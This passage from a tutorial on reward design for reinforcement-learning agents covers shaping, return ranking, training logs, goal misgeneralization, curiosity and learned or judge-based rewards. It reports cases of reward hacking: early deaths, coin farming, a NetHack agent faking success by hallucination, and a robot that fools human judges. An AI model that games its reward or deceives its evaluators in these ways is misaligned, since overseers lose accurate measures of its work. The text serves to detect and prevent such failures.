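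### Time penalties and wrong goals

A time penalty is close to the safe form but omits an important part of it, a large negative reward at the end of the episode. With γ = 0.99, a constant potential of 10 gives every ordinary step a shaping reward of 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1, the same as the penalty used earlier. The safe form also requires a last reward of −10, which equals the discounted sum of the penalties the agent would have received from that step on if the episode had never ended.

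Adding the final shaping reward would remove the incentive to die early, but it would also remove the incentive to hurry, apart from whatever the discount factor already provides. Shaping in its safe form cannot change which policy is best, so a designer who wants speed has to build that preference into the goal reward.

By the theorem, adding a potential does not change which policy is best, so it cannot correct faults in the goal reward. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and γ = 1, an agent that finishes one attempt in three still earns more by jumping into the pit, whatever potential the designer adds. The boat in CoastRunners would also still do best by circling, because the fault was in the score.

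*When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out that a milestone bonus given only once can't accumulate, but can still change which route the agent prefers. For example, a coin worth 3 could draw the agent to the edge of a pit. To use coins purely as guidance, a designer could set Φ to 3 times the number of coins collected, and to zero at the end of the episode. The agent would gain a reward on picking up a coin and lose it by the end, so no coin would be worth dying for.

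### What the agent learns along the way

The theorem is about how policies rank, and an agent may still be far from finding the best one. On the invented level, with γ = 1 and a terminal potential of zero, every episode that ends in death returns −15, whether the agent died at tile 10 or tile 150. Designers wanted shaping to avoid this same flat return.

An evolution strategy like the one Chrabaszcz and colleagues used on Q\*bert compares only the total reward of whole episodes, so such a potential would give it no guidance. The plain distance reward does guide it, because the agent keeps credit for a failed attempt, but keeping that credit also loses the guarantee that the potential provides.

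Algorithms that update their estimates after every step, such as Q-learning, can benefit because they react to the shaping reward before the rest of the episode cancels it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) shows that, for several such algorithms, an agent that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping but starts with its estimates set according to Φ. The potential therefore acts as a first guess that experience gradually replaces.

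A potential helps most when it is a good estimate of the best return available from each state. Klassen notes that if Φ(s) equals the return the best policy would get from s, the best return in the shaped task is zero from every state, which should make learning easy. Ng and colleagues approximated this potential in a gridworld where each step has a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, with the agent otherwise going in a random direction. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps needed, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents with a potential of this kind learned to navigate faster.

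At the wall on the invented level, Mario's position is a poor estimate of how close he is to finishing. With Φ = x and γ = 0.99, standing still at tile 120 earns a shaping reward of −1.2 and stepping back earns −2.19, so an agent that has never got past the wall still has a reason to stay. Setting the potential to minus the number of steps left along the route would instead favor stepping back. If 120 steps remain, standing still earns 1.2 and stepping back toward the springboard earns 2.19. The designer has to know the route to write this potential, which is easy for one level but hard for a whole game.

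However, potentials based on the distance left can reward an agent for dying. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a gridworld with lava, in which the potential runs from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Halfway to the goal in a straight line, the best step forward earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5 because the potential rises from −0.5 to 0. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total shaping reward, so only the goal reward makes reaching the goal better. An agent that hasn't yet learned what comes after a step forward could easily mistake the lava for the better choice.

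Making the potential smaller helps. The theorem holds at any scale, so a designer can use Φ = 0.1x instead of Φ = x. The last step to the flag then gives 50 − 19.9 = 30.1, and dying at tile 150 gives −30. Both rewards now have the sign that a person would expect, and so do the agent's first estimates of them. The rewards for progress along the way are also weaker, so the scale is worth testing.

The guess can also change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an earlier proof that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes, so a designer can improve the potential as the agent learns.

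### How rarely one reward can replace another

Most shaped rewards are hackable under the strict test described at the beginning. Potential-based shaping passes the test because the shaped and unshaped rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues show how few other changes to a reward are safe. They imagine a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, so the pair of rewards, incomplete and full, is hackable. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, and the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, the pair is safe, because no choice of rooms earns more under the incomplete reward while being worse under the full one.

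The incomplete reward is no longer safe when the robot can act partly at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under this reward. Cleaning the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time earns 0.9, although it gets nearly twice as much cleaning done. Agents that play platform games also often act partly at random, at least in training, so this case applies to them.

Skalse and colleagues prove that considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't solve the problem. Any finite set of policies has some pair of rewards that passes without being equivalent or constant, but a designer can seldom list in advance every policy that training might produce. The designer of a platform game agent can therefore keep to the safe form, or use something else and check the completion rate to see whether it did harm.

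### Rewards that depend on what came before

Some useful rewards depend on more than the current screen, such as the reward for the furthest point reached and the winning Sonic team's bonus for new screens.

The furthest point can be the potential once the designer adds it to the game state, and the ordinary theorem then applies. With γ = 0.99, standing still at the wall and stepping back from it both give −1.2. As with the earlier version of this reward, the agent has no reason to prefer the wall, and the surplus for standing far to the right is gone.

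Curiosity bonuses are harder to handle because they may depend on everything the agent has seen, including in earlier episodes, and they change as it learns. Forbes and colleagues recount a 2015 attempt to convert any reward into one that preserves the agent's best choice. Other researchers showed in 2022 that the conversion does this only for the first action of an episode. They instead faded the shaping out to zero during training, which also removes the help it gives.

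Forbes and colleagues let the potential depend on any set of variables, including the agent's full history, and give two methods for converting an existing bonus to this form. The agent gets a bonus when it finds something new, but as before, other rewards in the same episode offset it, so collecting bonuses can't make a policy look better than it is. In two gridworlds, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, the methods kept agents from settling on a worse policy and in some cases sped up training. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on what the agent does later. This rules out most rewards for "empowerment", which encourage an agent to keep its future options open.

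## Checking a reward before and during training

No potential can correct a faulty goal reward, so the designer also has to check the reward as a whole. The easiest check can be done before any training, with only a list of plays and some arithmetic.

### Ranking plays by return

An agent learns to increase the sum of its rewards, but people often choose those rewards one situation at a time. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write a reward for Hungry Thirsty, a small gridworld. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 1 for being neither, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Each number looks sensible alone, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at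 the water and drink forever, because that earns 0.3 on most steps.

According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of participants reasoned about how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up. Ranking whole plays forces the designer to add up the rewards in each one.

Suppose the draft reward for the invented level gives 50 for the flag, −15 for dying, −0.1 per step, 1 for each new tile, and 3 for a coin at tile 20 that returns every 20 steps. A revised reward, using the repairs from earlier sections, gives 50 for the flag plus 0.1 for each step left, −15 for any kind of failure, 0.1 for each new tile, and 0.3 for the coin, only once. The slow finish in the table includes a 700-step wait at the wall.

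| Play | Draft, γ = 1 | Draft, γ = 0.99 | Revised, γ = 0.99 | Revised, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean finish, 250 steps | 228 | 76.3 | 18.3 | 115.4 |
| Slow finish, 950 steps | 158 | 61.1 | 7.1 | 36.1 |
| Die one tile short of the flag | 162 | 70.9 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Die in the first pit | −6 | −5.0 | −12.6 | −13.9 |
| Stand still at the start | −100 | −10.0 | 0.0 | −5.5 |
| Pace at the wall until the limit | 23 | 61.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
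| Stay at the coin until the limit | 70 | 21.7 | 2.1 | −3.2 |

According to the designer's note, finishing matters most and speed only breaks ties, so both finishes should rank above all five failures. Although the top row alone doesn't show it, the draft breaks this rule at both discount factors, because dying one tile short of the flag earns a higher return than finishing slowly.

The revised reward ranks the finishes correctly. But with γ = 0.99, the slow finish beats pacing at the wall by less than 0.01, which is too small a difference for an agent to learn from. With γ = 0.999, the difference is 30. Recording the gaps between returns as well as their order helps catch this problem.

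In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox suggests a quick way to check how far ahead a discount factor reaches. Discounting reduces a reward to a tenth of its value after log 0.1 / log γ steps, which is 229 steps for γ = 0.99 and about 2,300 for γ = 0.999. Knox also warns that clipping can shrink a huge penalty to the size of a small reward, so the ranking should use the rewards that the learning algorithm receives.

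### Ranking gambles

A policy seldom produces the same play every time, so the designer should also compare risks. Take three plays, with A worse than B and B worse than C. At some probability p, getting C with probability p and A otherwise is worth exactly as much as getting B for certain:

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A).

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* calls p the indifference point and compares it with the risk that people would accept.

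On the invented level, A is dying one tile short of the flag, B is the slow finish and C is the clean finish. With γ = 1, the revised reward gives them 5.2, 75.3 and 145.3, so p is 50%. An agent that rushes, dies in just under half its episodes and finishes cleanly in the rest would earn more on average than one that plays slowly and always finishes. The revised reward ranks single plays correctly but fails this test badly.

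Cutting the time bonus to 0.01 per remaining step raises p to 90%. But with γ = 0.999, p drops back to about 50%, because the slow finish comes 700 steps later and discounting halves its value. So part of the haste comes from the discount factor, not a reward term.

Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that ends and treating the learning algorithm's γ as a separate setting. That suggests calculating every return twice, once with γ = 1 to check whether the reward describes the task, and once with the training γ to see what the agent has an incentive to learn.

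### What the checks found in published rewards

The driving review applied these comparisons to published work on self-driving cars. It covered 19 papers and examined ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to their authors. For nine rewards, it could estimate the returns of two cars, one that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Under seven of them, the car that crashed had the higher return.

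The other two failed the comparison of risks. The review roughly estimated that even the most cautious reward would favor driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, so road-safety standards don't apply to it. The review also calculated returns without discounting, but nearly all the papers used discounting in training, so the agents' actual incentives may have differed. Still, designers could have found the fault in most of these rewards with a few minutes of addition.

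A severe penalty for crashing could teach a clumsy agent not to drive at all, and a severe penalty for dying could teach the agent on the invented level to stand still. The review suggests giving the agent a better starting policy, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Either way, the designer sets the true value in advance and doesn't lower it to suit an unskilled agent.

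These two comparisons are part of a list of eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What it might find in a platform game |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A distance reward that isn't a change in potential |
| Order of plays | A death near the flag that returns more than a slow finish |
| Tolerance of risk | A time bonus that makes rushing worthwhile at a 50% risk of death |
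| Loopholes an agent can learn | A coin that keeps returning |
| Missing outcomes | No reward for the flag, as in gym-super-mario-bros |
| Redundant outcomes | A clock penalty and a separate penalty for standing still |
| Tuning by trial and error | Weights that someone adjusted until one agent did well |
| Incomplete description | No mention of γ or of what ends an episode |

The review judged that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. It examined eight of those in detail, and none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Only one of the ten papers it examined in detail gave the full reward, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the length of a step.

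*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can check by hand for every unwanted behavior in a task as complex as driving. Platform games are easier to check because a designer can script most plays in an afternoon, but those scripts cover only the plays the designer thought of.

Scripting behavior that no person would try can help check a reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares ways of having language models write and revise rewards, used two such scripts on simulated humanoid robots. One hopped while facing backward and the other rocked in place. On tasks that called for walking or crawling, they scored about as well as trained agents. For a platform game, a designer might script jumping on the spot, hugging each wall, or dying just after collecting each coin.

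The comparison can also run automatically. Before training with a new reward, CARD, one of the methods in that study, checks whether the reward ranks stored successes from earlier rounds above stored failures. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* measures how closely a reward's ranking agrees with a person's. According to the paper, the result can mislead if the person's stated ranking doesn't reflect what they really want. The note for the invented level guards against this because the designer wrote it before seeing any returns.

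### What to log during training

For every episode, the designer should record whether the agent reached the flag, how many steps it took, where and how the episode ended, and the total from each reward term.

MO-Gymnasium's version of Mario already returns five separate reward terms, for horizontal movement, time, death, coins and defeated enemies. None of them rewards reaching the flag, so the designer has to log completion separately.

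Recording each reward term separately shows where a return came from. Under the draft reward with γ = 1, an agent that stays at the coin earns 70. That total could be mistaken for a decent partial run, but not once it is split into 150 from coins, 20 from distance and −100 from time.

Knox recommends keeping the shaping reward in a separate function and plotting the shaped return and the true return on the same chart. If the shaped return keeps rising after the true return has levelled off, the agent has started to optimise the shaping reward instead of the task. *Correlated Proxies* bases its definition of reward hacking on the same pattern, in which the proxy and the true reward are correlated under an ordinary policy but stop being correlated once training optimises the proxy. Return and completion rate can therefore match well in the first thousand episodes and still diverge in the next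 thousand.

There is some evidence that these records help people or programs improve a reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for automatic reward writing and found that only four clearly helped. Two of these were summarizing the feedback from training and choosing between candidate rewards by measured success at the task.

The table lists common signs in the log. Earlier sections give the arithmetic for early death, idling and farming.

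| Sign | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Return rises while completion rate stays flat | The agent collects shaping rewards without finishing | Which term is rising |
| Return rises, episodes get shorter, and most deaths are at the first hazard | Early death to escape the time penalty | The return of an honest attempt that fails |
| Finished runs get faster while completion rate falls | Haste | Deaths at places with a safe alternative |
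| Episodes reach the time limit with almost no movement | Idling | The return of standing still |
| The distance term exceeds the length of the level | Pacing | Whether a step to the left subtracts reward |
| The coin or enemy term grows with episode length | Farming | Whether the event can repeat |
| Return and completion rate are both flat, and episodes end at one spot | Failure to explore, or a missing skill | The return of a scripted finish |
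| Completion rate rises while return barely changes | The flag reward is missing or too small | The flag's share of the return |
| Completion rate is high in training and low on changed levels | A wrongly generalised goal, or a missing skill | Recordings from the changed levels |

Trends are more useful here than single readings, because every untrained agent dies at the first hazard. If an agent has learned to clear that hazard and then goes back to dying there, the time penalty is a better explanation than lack of skill.

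*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports that reward hacking usually developed gradually, but appeared suddenly in 24% of cases and came and went in 9%. A designer who checks only the final agent could miss the cases that come and go.

### Scoring a finish under the same reward

If the log shows that every episode ends at the wall, the designer can compare the agent's return with that of a finished run to tell whether the reward is faulty or the agent is trapped. A person or a script can play the finished run, but the designer should score it with the code used in training, including the same discount factor, clipping and rules for ending an episode.

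Whether dying earns more than finishing depends on how well the agent finishes. Under the draft reward with γ = 1, an agent that dies one tile short of the flag earns 162, which is more than the slow finish (158) but less than the clean one (228). Scoring both finishes shows that the reward ranks some failures above some finishes, but that an agent that could play cleanly would still do better by finishing.

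The designer should also score a few failed attempts to finish the level, because a reward can favor giving up for a beginner even when it favors finishing for an expert, as the time penalty did.

An agent may also finish the level but do something odd along the way, such as circling a coin ten times. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests editing the recorded play as little as possible to remove the odd behavior, then scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

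### When the agent learned the wrong goal

Some agents do well throughout training and fail only on a new level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple platform game that generates its own levels. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

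In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left and has to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, made the coin the only source of reward and ended an episode when the agent took the coin, died or reached 1,000 steps. Langosco and colleagues also used a single reward, 10 for the coin, and trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach.

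The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Too little training is an unlikely explanation, because *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up on the same problem, trained its standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and also describes it as misgeneralising.

In training, getting the coin, going to the wall and moving right all led the agent to the same place. To tell the last two apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, so its policy was to move right.

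The value estimate, the part of the network that predicts future reward, did not match the agent's behavior. Over 950 images, the estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the plotted episode, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going. A designer who inspected only the value estimate would have drawn the wrong conclusion about where the agent was heading.

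The agents responded to the coin to some extent. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and their agents missed the real one somewhat less often.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. In a maze game, though, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the goal over a fairly large area before the agent stopped relying on the goal's usual location. The amount of variety needed seems to depend on the game.

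In another maze, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. On a recording this would look like farming, but a log of reward terms would rule that out by showing that the keys earned nothing.

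The log of rewards also shows whether an agent has a wrongly generalised goal or is reward hacking. Langosco and colleagues point out that a faulty reward gives unintended behavior a high score, while an agent with a wrongly generalised goal scores poorly on the reward it trained with. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the moved coin without touching it earns 0, and a scripted run to the coin earns 10. If an agent trained with the default Mario reward ran past a goal in the middle of a level, it would earn more than a run that stopped at the goal, because that reward increases with distance. Both agents would run past the goal, but the CoinRun agent needs more varied training levels, while the Mario agent needs a different reward.

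An agent can also score low on a changed level because it lacks a skill, so the designer has to watch recordings to find the cause. An agent that dies or gets stuck lacks a skill, while one that gets past every hazard but misses the goal has learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test to distinguish the two cases, but they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical outside small environments.

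### Automatic detection

Watching recordings takes time, so some researchers have tried to automate it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma built six detectors for different kinds of reward hacking and combined their results. One compares the proxy reward with the true objective, another looks for unusual sequences of actions, and another flags impossible scores. The first version of their paper covered 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. The January 2026 revision, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, uses the method named in its title and also covers language models.

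Three experts labelled 2,156 of the original episodes, and the published error rates are based only on these. The detectors had a precision of 78.4%, so about one alarm in five was false. Their recall was 81.7%, so they missed nearly one case in five. The other 13,091 episodes were labelled by agreement among the detectors themselves, which Shihab and colleagues acknowledge is circular.

The precision would be much lower where hacking is rare. The experts found hacking in 21.3% of the labelled episodes, and the published rates imply that the detectors raised a false alarm in about 6% of the rest. If only 2% of episodes involved hacking and the detectors had the same error rates, nearly four in five alarms would be false.

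None of the 15 environments is a platform game, and the most accurate of the six detectors uses the ratio of the proxy reward to the true objective. If the true objective is completion, every unfinished episode scores zero on it, so the ratio is undefined for the episodes the designer needs to check. Shihab and colleagues also say that their method requires a well-defined true objective. A designer who can measure completion can already use a simpler test, the chart of return against completion rate. The detectors could still help find the few episodes worth watching among thousands.

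### Revising the reward without overfitting it

When a check turns up a fault, the designer changes the reward and trains again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. This approach risks fitting the reward to one learning algorithm and its settings.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on Hungry Thirsty with 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed the discount factor, γ, and ranked the rewards again. The agreement between the rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one reward, agents spent about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps without hunger at γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

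Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 human-written rewards, the agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. So how well a reward works with PPO may be a poor predictor of how well it will work with a deep Q-network.

The 30 participants each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it. That figure depends on a broad definition of overfitting. Booth and colleagues counted a final reward as overfitted if any of the participant's other attempts beat it by 20,000 steps, only 2% of the steps in training, with any of three standard algorithms. Some gaps were far larger. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with a deep Q-network, then submitted one that scored 1,031.

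The other main result, which doesn't depend on that definition, is that 83% of the submitted rewards had the right best policy when the food and water were close together, but only 47% did when they were at opposite corners. The platform equivalent is a reward that works on World 1-1 but fails on a level where the route doubles back. Hungry Thirsty is a single small gridworld, so these percentages may not carry over to platform games. The designer can still easily test for the same fault by ranking the plays again on the most awkward level the agent will face.

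It also makes sense to train an agent on the final reward with a second algorithm or a different γ, and on levels not used for tuning. If the completion rate drops sharply, the designer has fitted the reward to the original set-up.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* accepts trial and error in two cases. The first is when the designer is tuning a shaping reward that is kept separate from the true reward. The second is when watching the agent, for instance as it slips through a wall, changes the designer's mind about what counts as success. In that case, the designer should update the note before changing the reward.

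## Alternatives to a hand-written shaping reward

On a level with an awkward route, a designer can revise a reward many times and still not know what to write. Several methods guide the agent with other signals, such as its own surprise, recordings of people playing, or the choices of a judge who compares plays. Another method keeps the reward but replaces some penalties with limits. All of these methods can fail, and many of their failures also occur with hand-written rewards.

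### Curiosity

A *curiosity bonus* comes from a second network that learns to predict the next screen from the current screen and the chosen action. The reward is the size of its error:

r = η‖φ(s′) − f(φ(s), a)‖

s and s′ are the screens before and after action a, φ turns a screen into a short list of numbers, f is the prediction, and η sets the scale. As the predictions improve, the agent stops earning reward in familiar parts of the level and has to look for new ones.

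Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained agents on Super Mario Bros. in this way, with no reward from the game. To obtain φ, they trained another network to guess which action the agent took between two screens. This favors details that the agent's actions affect, rather than background animation. They also tried the method in a 3D game based on Doom, including a version with noise on the screen that the agent couldn't control.

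A curiosity reward suits Mario because most of what the agent hasn't seen lies to the right. Dying may be surprising at first, but it sends the agent back to the part of the level it knows best. At the wall on the invented level, a curiosity reward has an advantage over the signed distance reward because it doesn't penalize the agent for walking back, and it rewards the first bounce on the springboard for being surprising.

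The curiosity bonus disappears once the agent can predict the whole level, so reaching the flag then earns no more than standing still. The agent can therefore finish a level once and then fail to finish it consistently, and it can spend long stretches of training standing still or stuck at a wall.

The bonus can also fail if the agent can keep earning it in one place. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Whidden trained on Pokémon Red, a role-playing game, with a reward for each screen that didn't closely match any earlier one. The reward soon got the agent out of the first room, but outdoors the agent stayed near a spot where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept producing new screens. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new. Moving water or flashing blocks in a platform level could cause the same problem, and too high a threshold would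 leave real progress unrewarded.

### Progress inferred from game memory

Unlike curiosity, a recording of someone playing the level gives information about where the flag is. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, extracted this information from the game's memory. The Nintendo console has only 2,048 bytes of general memory, and games usually keep values such as position and score at fixed places in it. Murphy recorded about 4,000 frames of play, a little over a minute, and used a program to find values that tended to rise. This method uses no information about what any byte means and assumes only that winning makes some numbers go up.

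One byte often isn't enough to measure progress. When Mario moves from World 1-4 to World 2-1, the level number falls from 4 to 1. The program therefore compares lists of bytes in *lexicographic order*, the way a dictionary orders words, so the level number matters only if the world numbers are equal. In the note for the invented level, the designer ranks completion and speed the same way.

A single order rarely fits a whole recording, because Mario sometimes has to go left. Murphy's program generates many orders from different parts of the recording and gives more weight to those that rose most from start to finish. Adding them up brings back the trade-offs that a single order rules out, because a gain in some orders can outweigh a loss in others.

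The program then searches for good moves instead of learning a policy. It saves the state of the game, tries 40 possible moves, follows each with 40 possible futures of 50 to 800 frames, and commits to the best 10 frames. If the lengths of the futures are evenly spread, each decision requires about 680,000 simulated frames. At Murphy's figure of half a millisecond per frame, a sixth of a second of play takes nearly six minutes to compute, though he reduced this by reusing earlier results.

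Early versions finished World 1-1 easily, but the method also failed in two familiar ways. The first was idling, because some bytes count frames or track the position in the music and so rise while Mario stands still. At times nearly all the futures consisted of pressing no buttons, and Murphy had to limit how much weight any one move could gain.

The other failure came in World 1-2, where a ledge with four coins leads to a dead end. Coins raise the score, which many of the orders include. Mario jumped onto the ledge and then pushed against the wall until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of computing on this part of the level.

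These faults are harder to find than the same faults in a hand-written reward. One of Murphy's orders used more than 40 memory locations, and the list doesn't mark which are frame counters. He also spent a long time tuning the search before he found, while writing the paper, a mistake in how the program weighted the orders. Fixing it improved play greatly.

### Progress learned from video

Video can supply similar information without access to the game's memory. Kimura and colleagues learned a reward from expert videos with no record of which buttons the players pressed. A network predicted the next frame, and the agent earned more reward the closer the real next frame came to that prediction.

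This reward is nearly a curiosity bonus with the sign reversed, since prediction errors lower it. The main difference is that the network learns from experts and stays fixed while the agent trains.

The typical failure is also reversed. In a simple version, the reward was 1 minus the prediction error. Enemies don't appear until Mario moves, so the opening screen is easy to predict, and the agent could collect positive rewards by staying there. Kimura and colleagues changed the reward to

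r = max(0, ζ − error),

where they chose ζ = 0.025 based on what the agent earned by standing at the start. This removes most of the reward for waiting there, but not necessarily at other quiet spots. The reward is also never negative, so wherever the network predicts well, the agent can gain by prolonging the episode.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, instead trained a network to estimate how far apart in time two frames of a video are. For frames u and v in a recording of T frames, the correct answer is

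(v − u)/(T − 1).

A network learns to estimate the distance between two frames, which is 1 from the first frame to the final one and −1 in the other direction. The network sees pairs in both orders, so it learns to give negative values to moves away from the goal. At each step, the agent receives the estimated distance from the previous frame to the new one, plus a reward for success.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten robot-arm tasks, with 100 videos of successful runs for each. After 200,000 steps of practice, agents succeeded almost every time on nine of the tasks. They also succeeded more often, and with less practice, than agents trained on the tasks' own hand-written reward. This is good evidence that a learned progress reward can replace a hand-written one, but platform games have early deaths and routes that double back, which the robot-arm tasks lacked.

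Doubling back is a particular problem because frames from different stages of a task can look the same. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a robot hand passes the same point four steps before the end and again one step before. A network given only single frames averages the two and estimates that 2.5 steps remain.

On the invented level, a clean run crosses the 20 tiles before the wall three times, twice going right and once going left. If the screens look the same each time, then for the network a step to the right counts as progress in two crossings and as lost progress in the third. A step to the right would earn about a third of the usual reward, and a step back toward the springboard would lose the same amount. The learned reward would trap the agent at the wall as the signed distance reward does, but less strongly.

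Liu and colleagues suggest showing the network several recent frames instead of one. In a platform game, the direction the character faces might also be enough to tell the crossings apart.

Recordings can also provide a starting policy instead of a reward. Dharna and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained an agent to imitate videos of people playing Minecraft, then continued with reinforcement learning and rewards for obtaining items. Despite this initial training, the agent learned an exploit. If it clicked an item in the recipe book and quickly closed the inventory, the item appeared without being made. The agent couldn't use the item, but it got the reward. A version that had imitated only the first few minutes of play didn't learn the exploit, perhaps because it was better at basic crafting.

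### Rewards from a judge

Good play is often easier to recognize than to define. A person or a language model can compare two moments of play and choose the better one, and a network can turn many such choices into a reward. The usual method assumes that the judge prefers moment a to moment b with probability

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

and adjusts the rewards r to fit the choices. If a has a reward 1 higher than b, the judge should choose it about 73% of the time.

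Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model as the judge for NetHack, the dungeon game described earlier. NetHack shows a short text message on 10% to 20% of screens, for example when a door opens. The researchers collected messages from games played by agents trained on the score, and used Meta's Llama 2 to pick the better message in each pair. A network trained on these choices then supplied the reward, so the language model didn't have to run while the agent trained.

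They also guarded against farming by dividing the reward for a message by a power of the number of times it had appeared in the episode. This is a less strict version of rewarding each event only once.

Agents trained only on the language model's reward got higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. Klissarov and colleagues explain that training on the score led agents deeper into the dungeon before they were strong enough. The language model's reward led them to fight more, gain experience and survive longer. On tasks that rewarded only reaching the third or fourth dungeon level, agents made progress with the language model's reward, while agents with only the task reward never succeeded.

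#### Hallucinating the goal

The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents received a reward of 50 for reaching her, in addition to the language model's reward. They succeeded in about 30% of episodes (40% in Dharna and colleagues' retelling), but they almost never left the first dungeon level.

They had instead learned to wait for a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. An agent killed the mold, ate it and began to hallucinate, which made other monsters appear as different characters. It then stayed near a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the Oracle. The code recorded this as a success because it checked only whether a nearby character looked like her.

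Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because two rewards that had seemed harmless separately led to the exploit when combined. The fault was in the task reward, which gave 50 for the wrong thing. Agents with that reward alone didn't find the exploit, probably because they seldom survived long enough or had too little reason to explore. The language model's reward exposed the fault by making the agents more capable.

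Plotting return against completion rate, one of the checks described earlier, would not have revealed this exploit, because the success rate came from the same faulty test as the reward and both rose together. The researchers found it by examining what the agents did. The Sonic benchmark's position test has the same weakness, which is another reason to watch some of the successful runs and to measure completion with separate code.

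When Klissarov and colleagues changed the test so that success didn't count during hallucinations, agents still succeeded, though less often. Rewording the language model's instructions while keeping nearly the same meaning also led agents to go down and find the real Oracle. Rewording is a fragile remedy, because nobody could have predicted from the wording which instructions would lead to the exploit.

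The instructions gave some control over behavior. Asking the language model to prefer agents that collect gold increased the gold they collected by 106%, and asking for combat increased kills by 150%. Asking for agents that go down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%. With this last instruction, the model's highest-rated messages included "The door resists!" and "You can see again", neither of which is about stairs. A designer can quickly check such a list before training.

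Most platform games show little text, so this method would need captions or a model that can evaluate images. Llama 2 is also far weaker than current models. A stronger model might produce better rewards, but it wouldn't have corrected the Oracle test.

#### Fooling the judge

A judge can also be wrong about what it sees. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people compared short clips of a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues to help people judge depth. An agent in a platform game could similarly look successful in a clip that ends just before it dies.

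Language models used as judges can make similar errors. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. The first model added comments listing skills the puzzles didn't need, and the second copied those skills into its labels. The remedy was to show the second model only the code. For a game, the equivalent is to show the judge what happened in the game but not the agent's own account of it.

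A language model can also write the reward as ordinary code. Code is easier to check because the designer can read each term and score a list of plays before training. But the code can have any of the faults of a hand-written reward, including unsafe shaping.

### Limits in place of penalties

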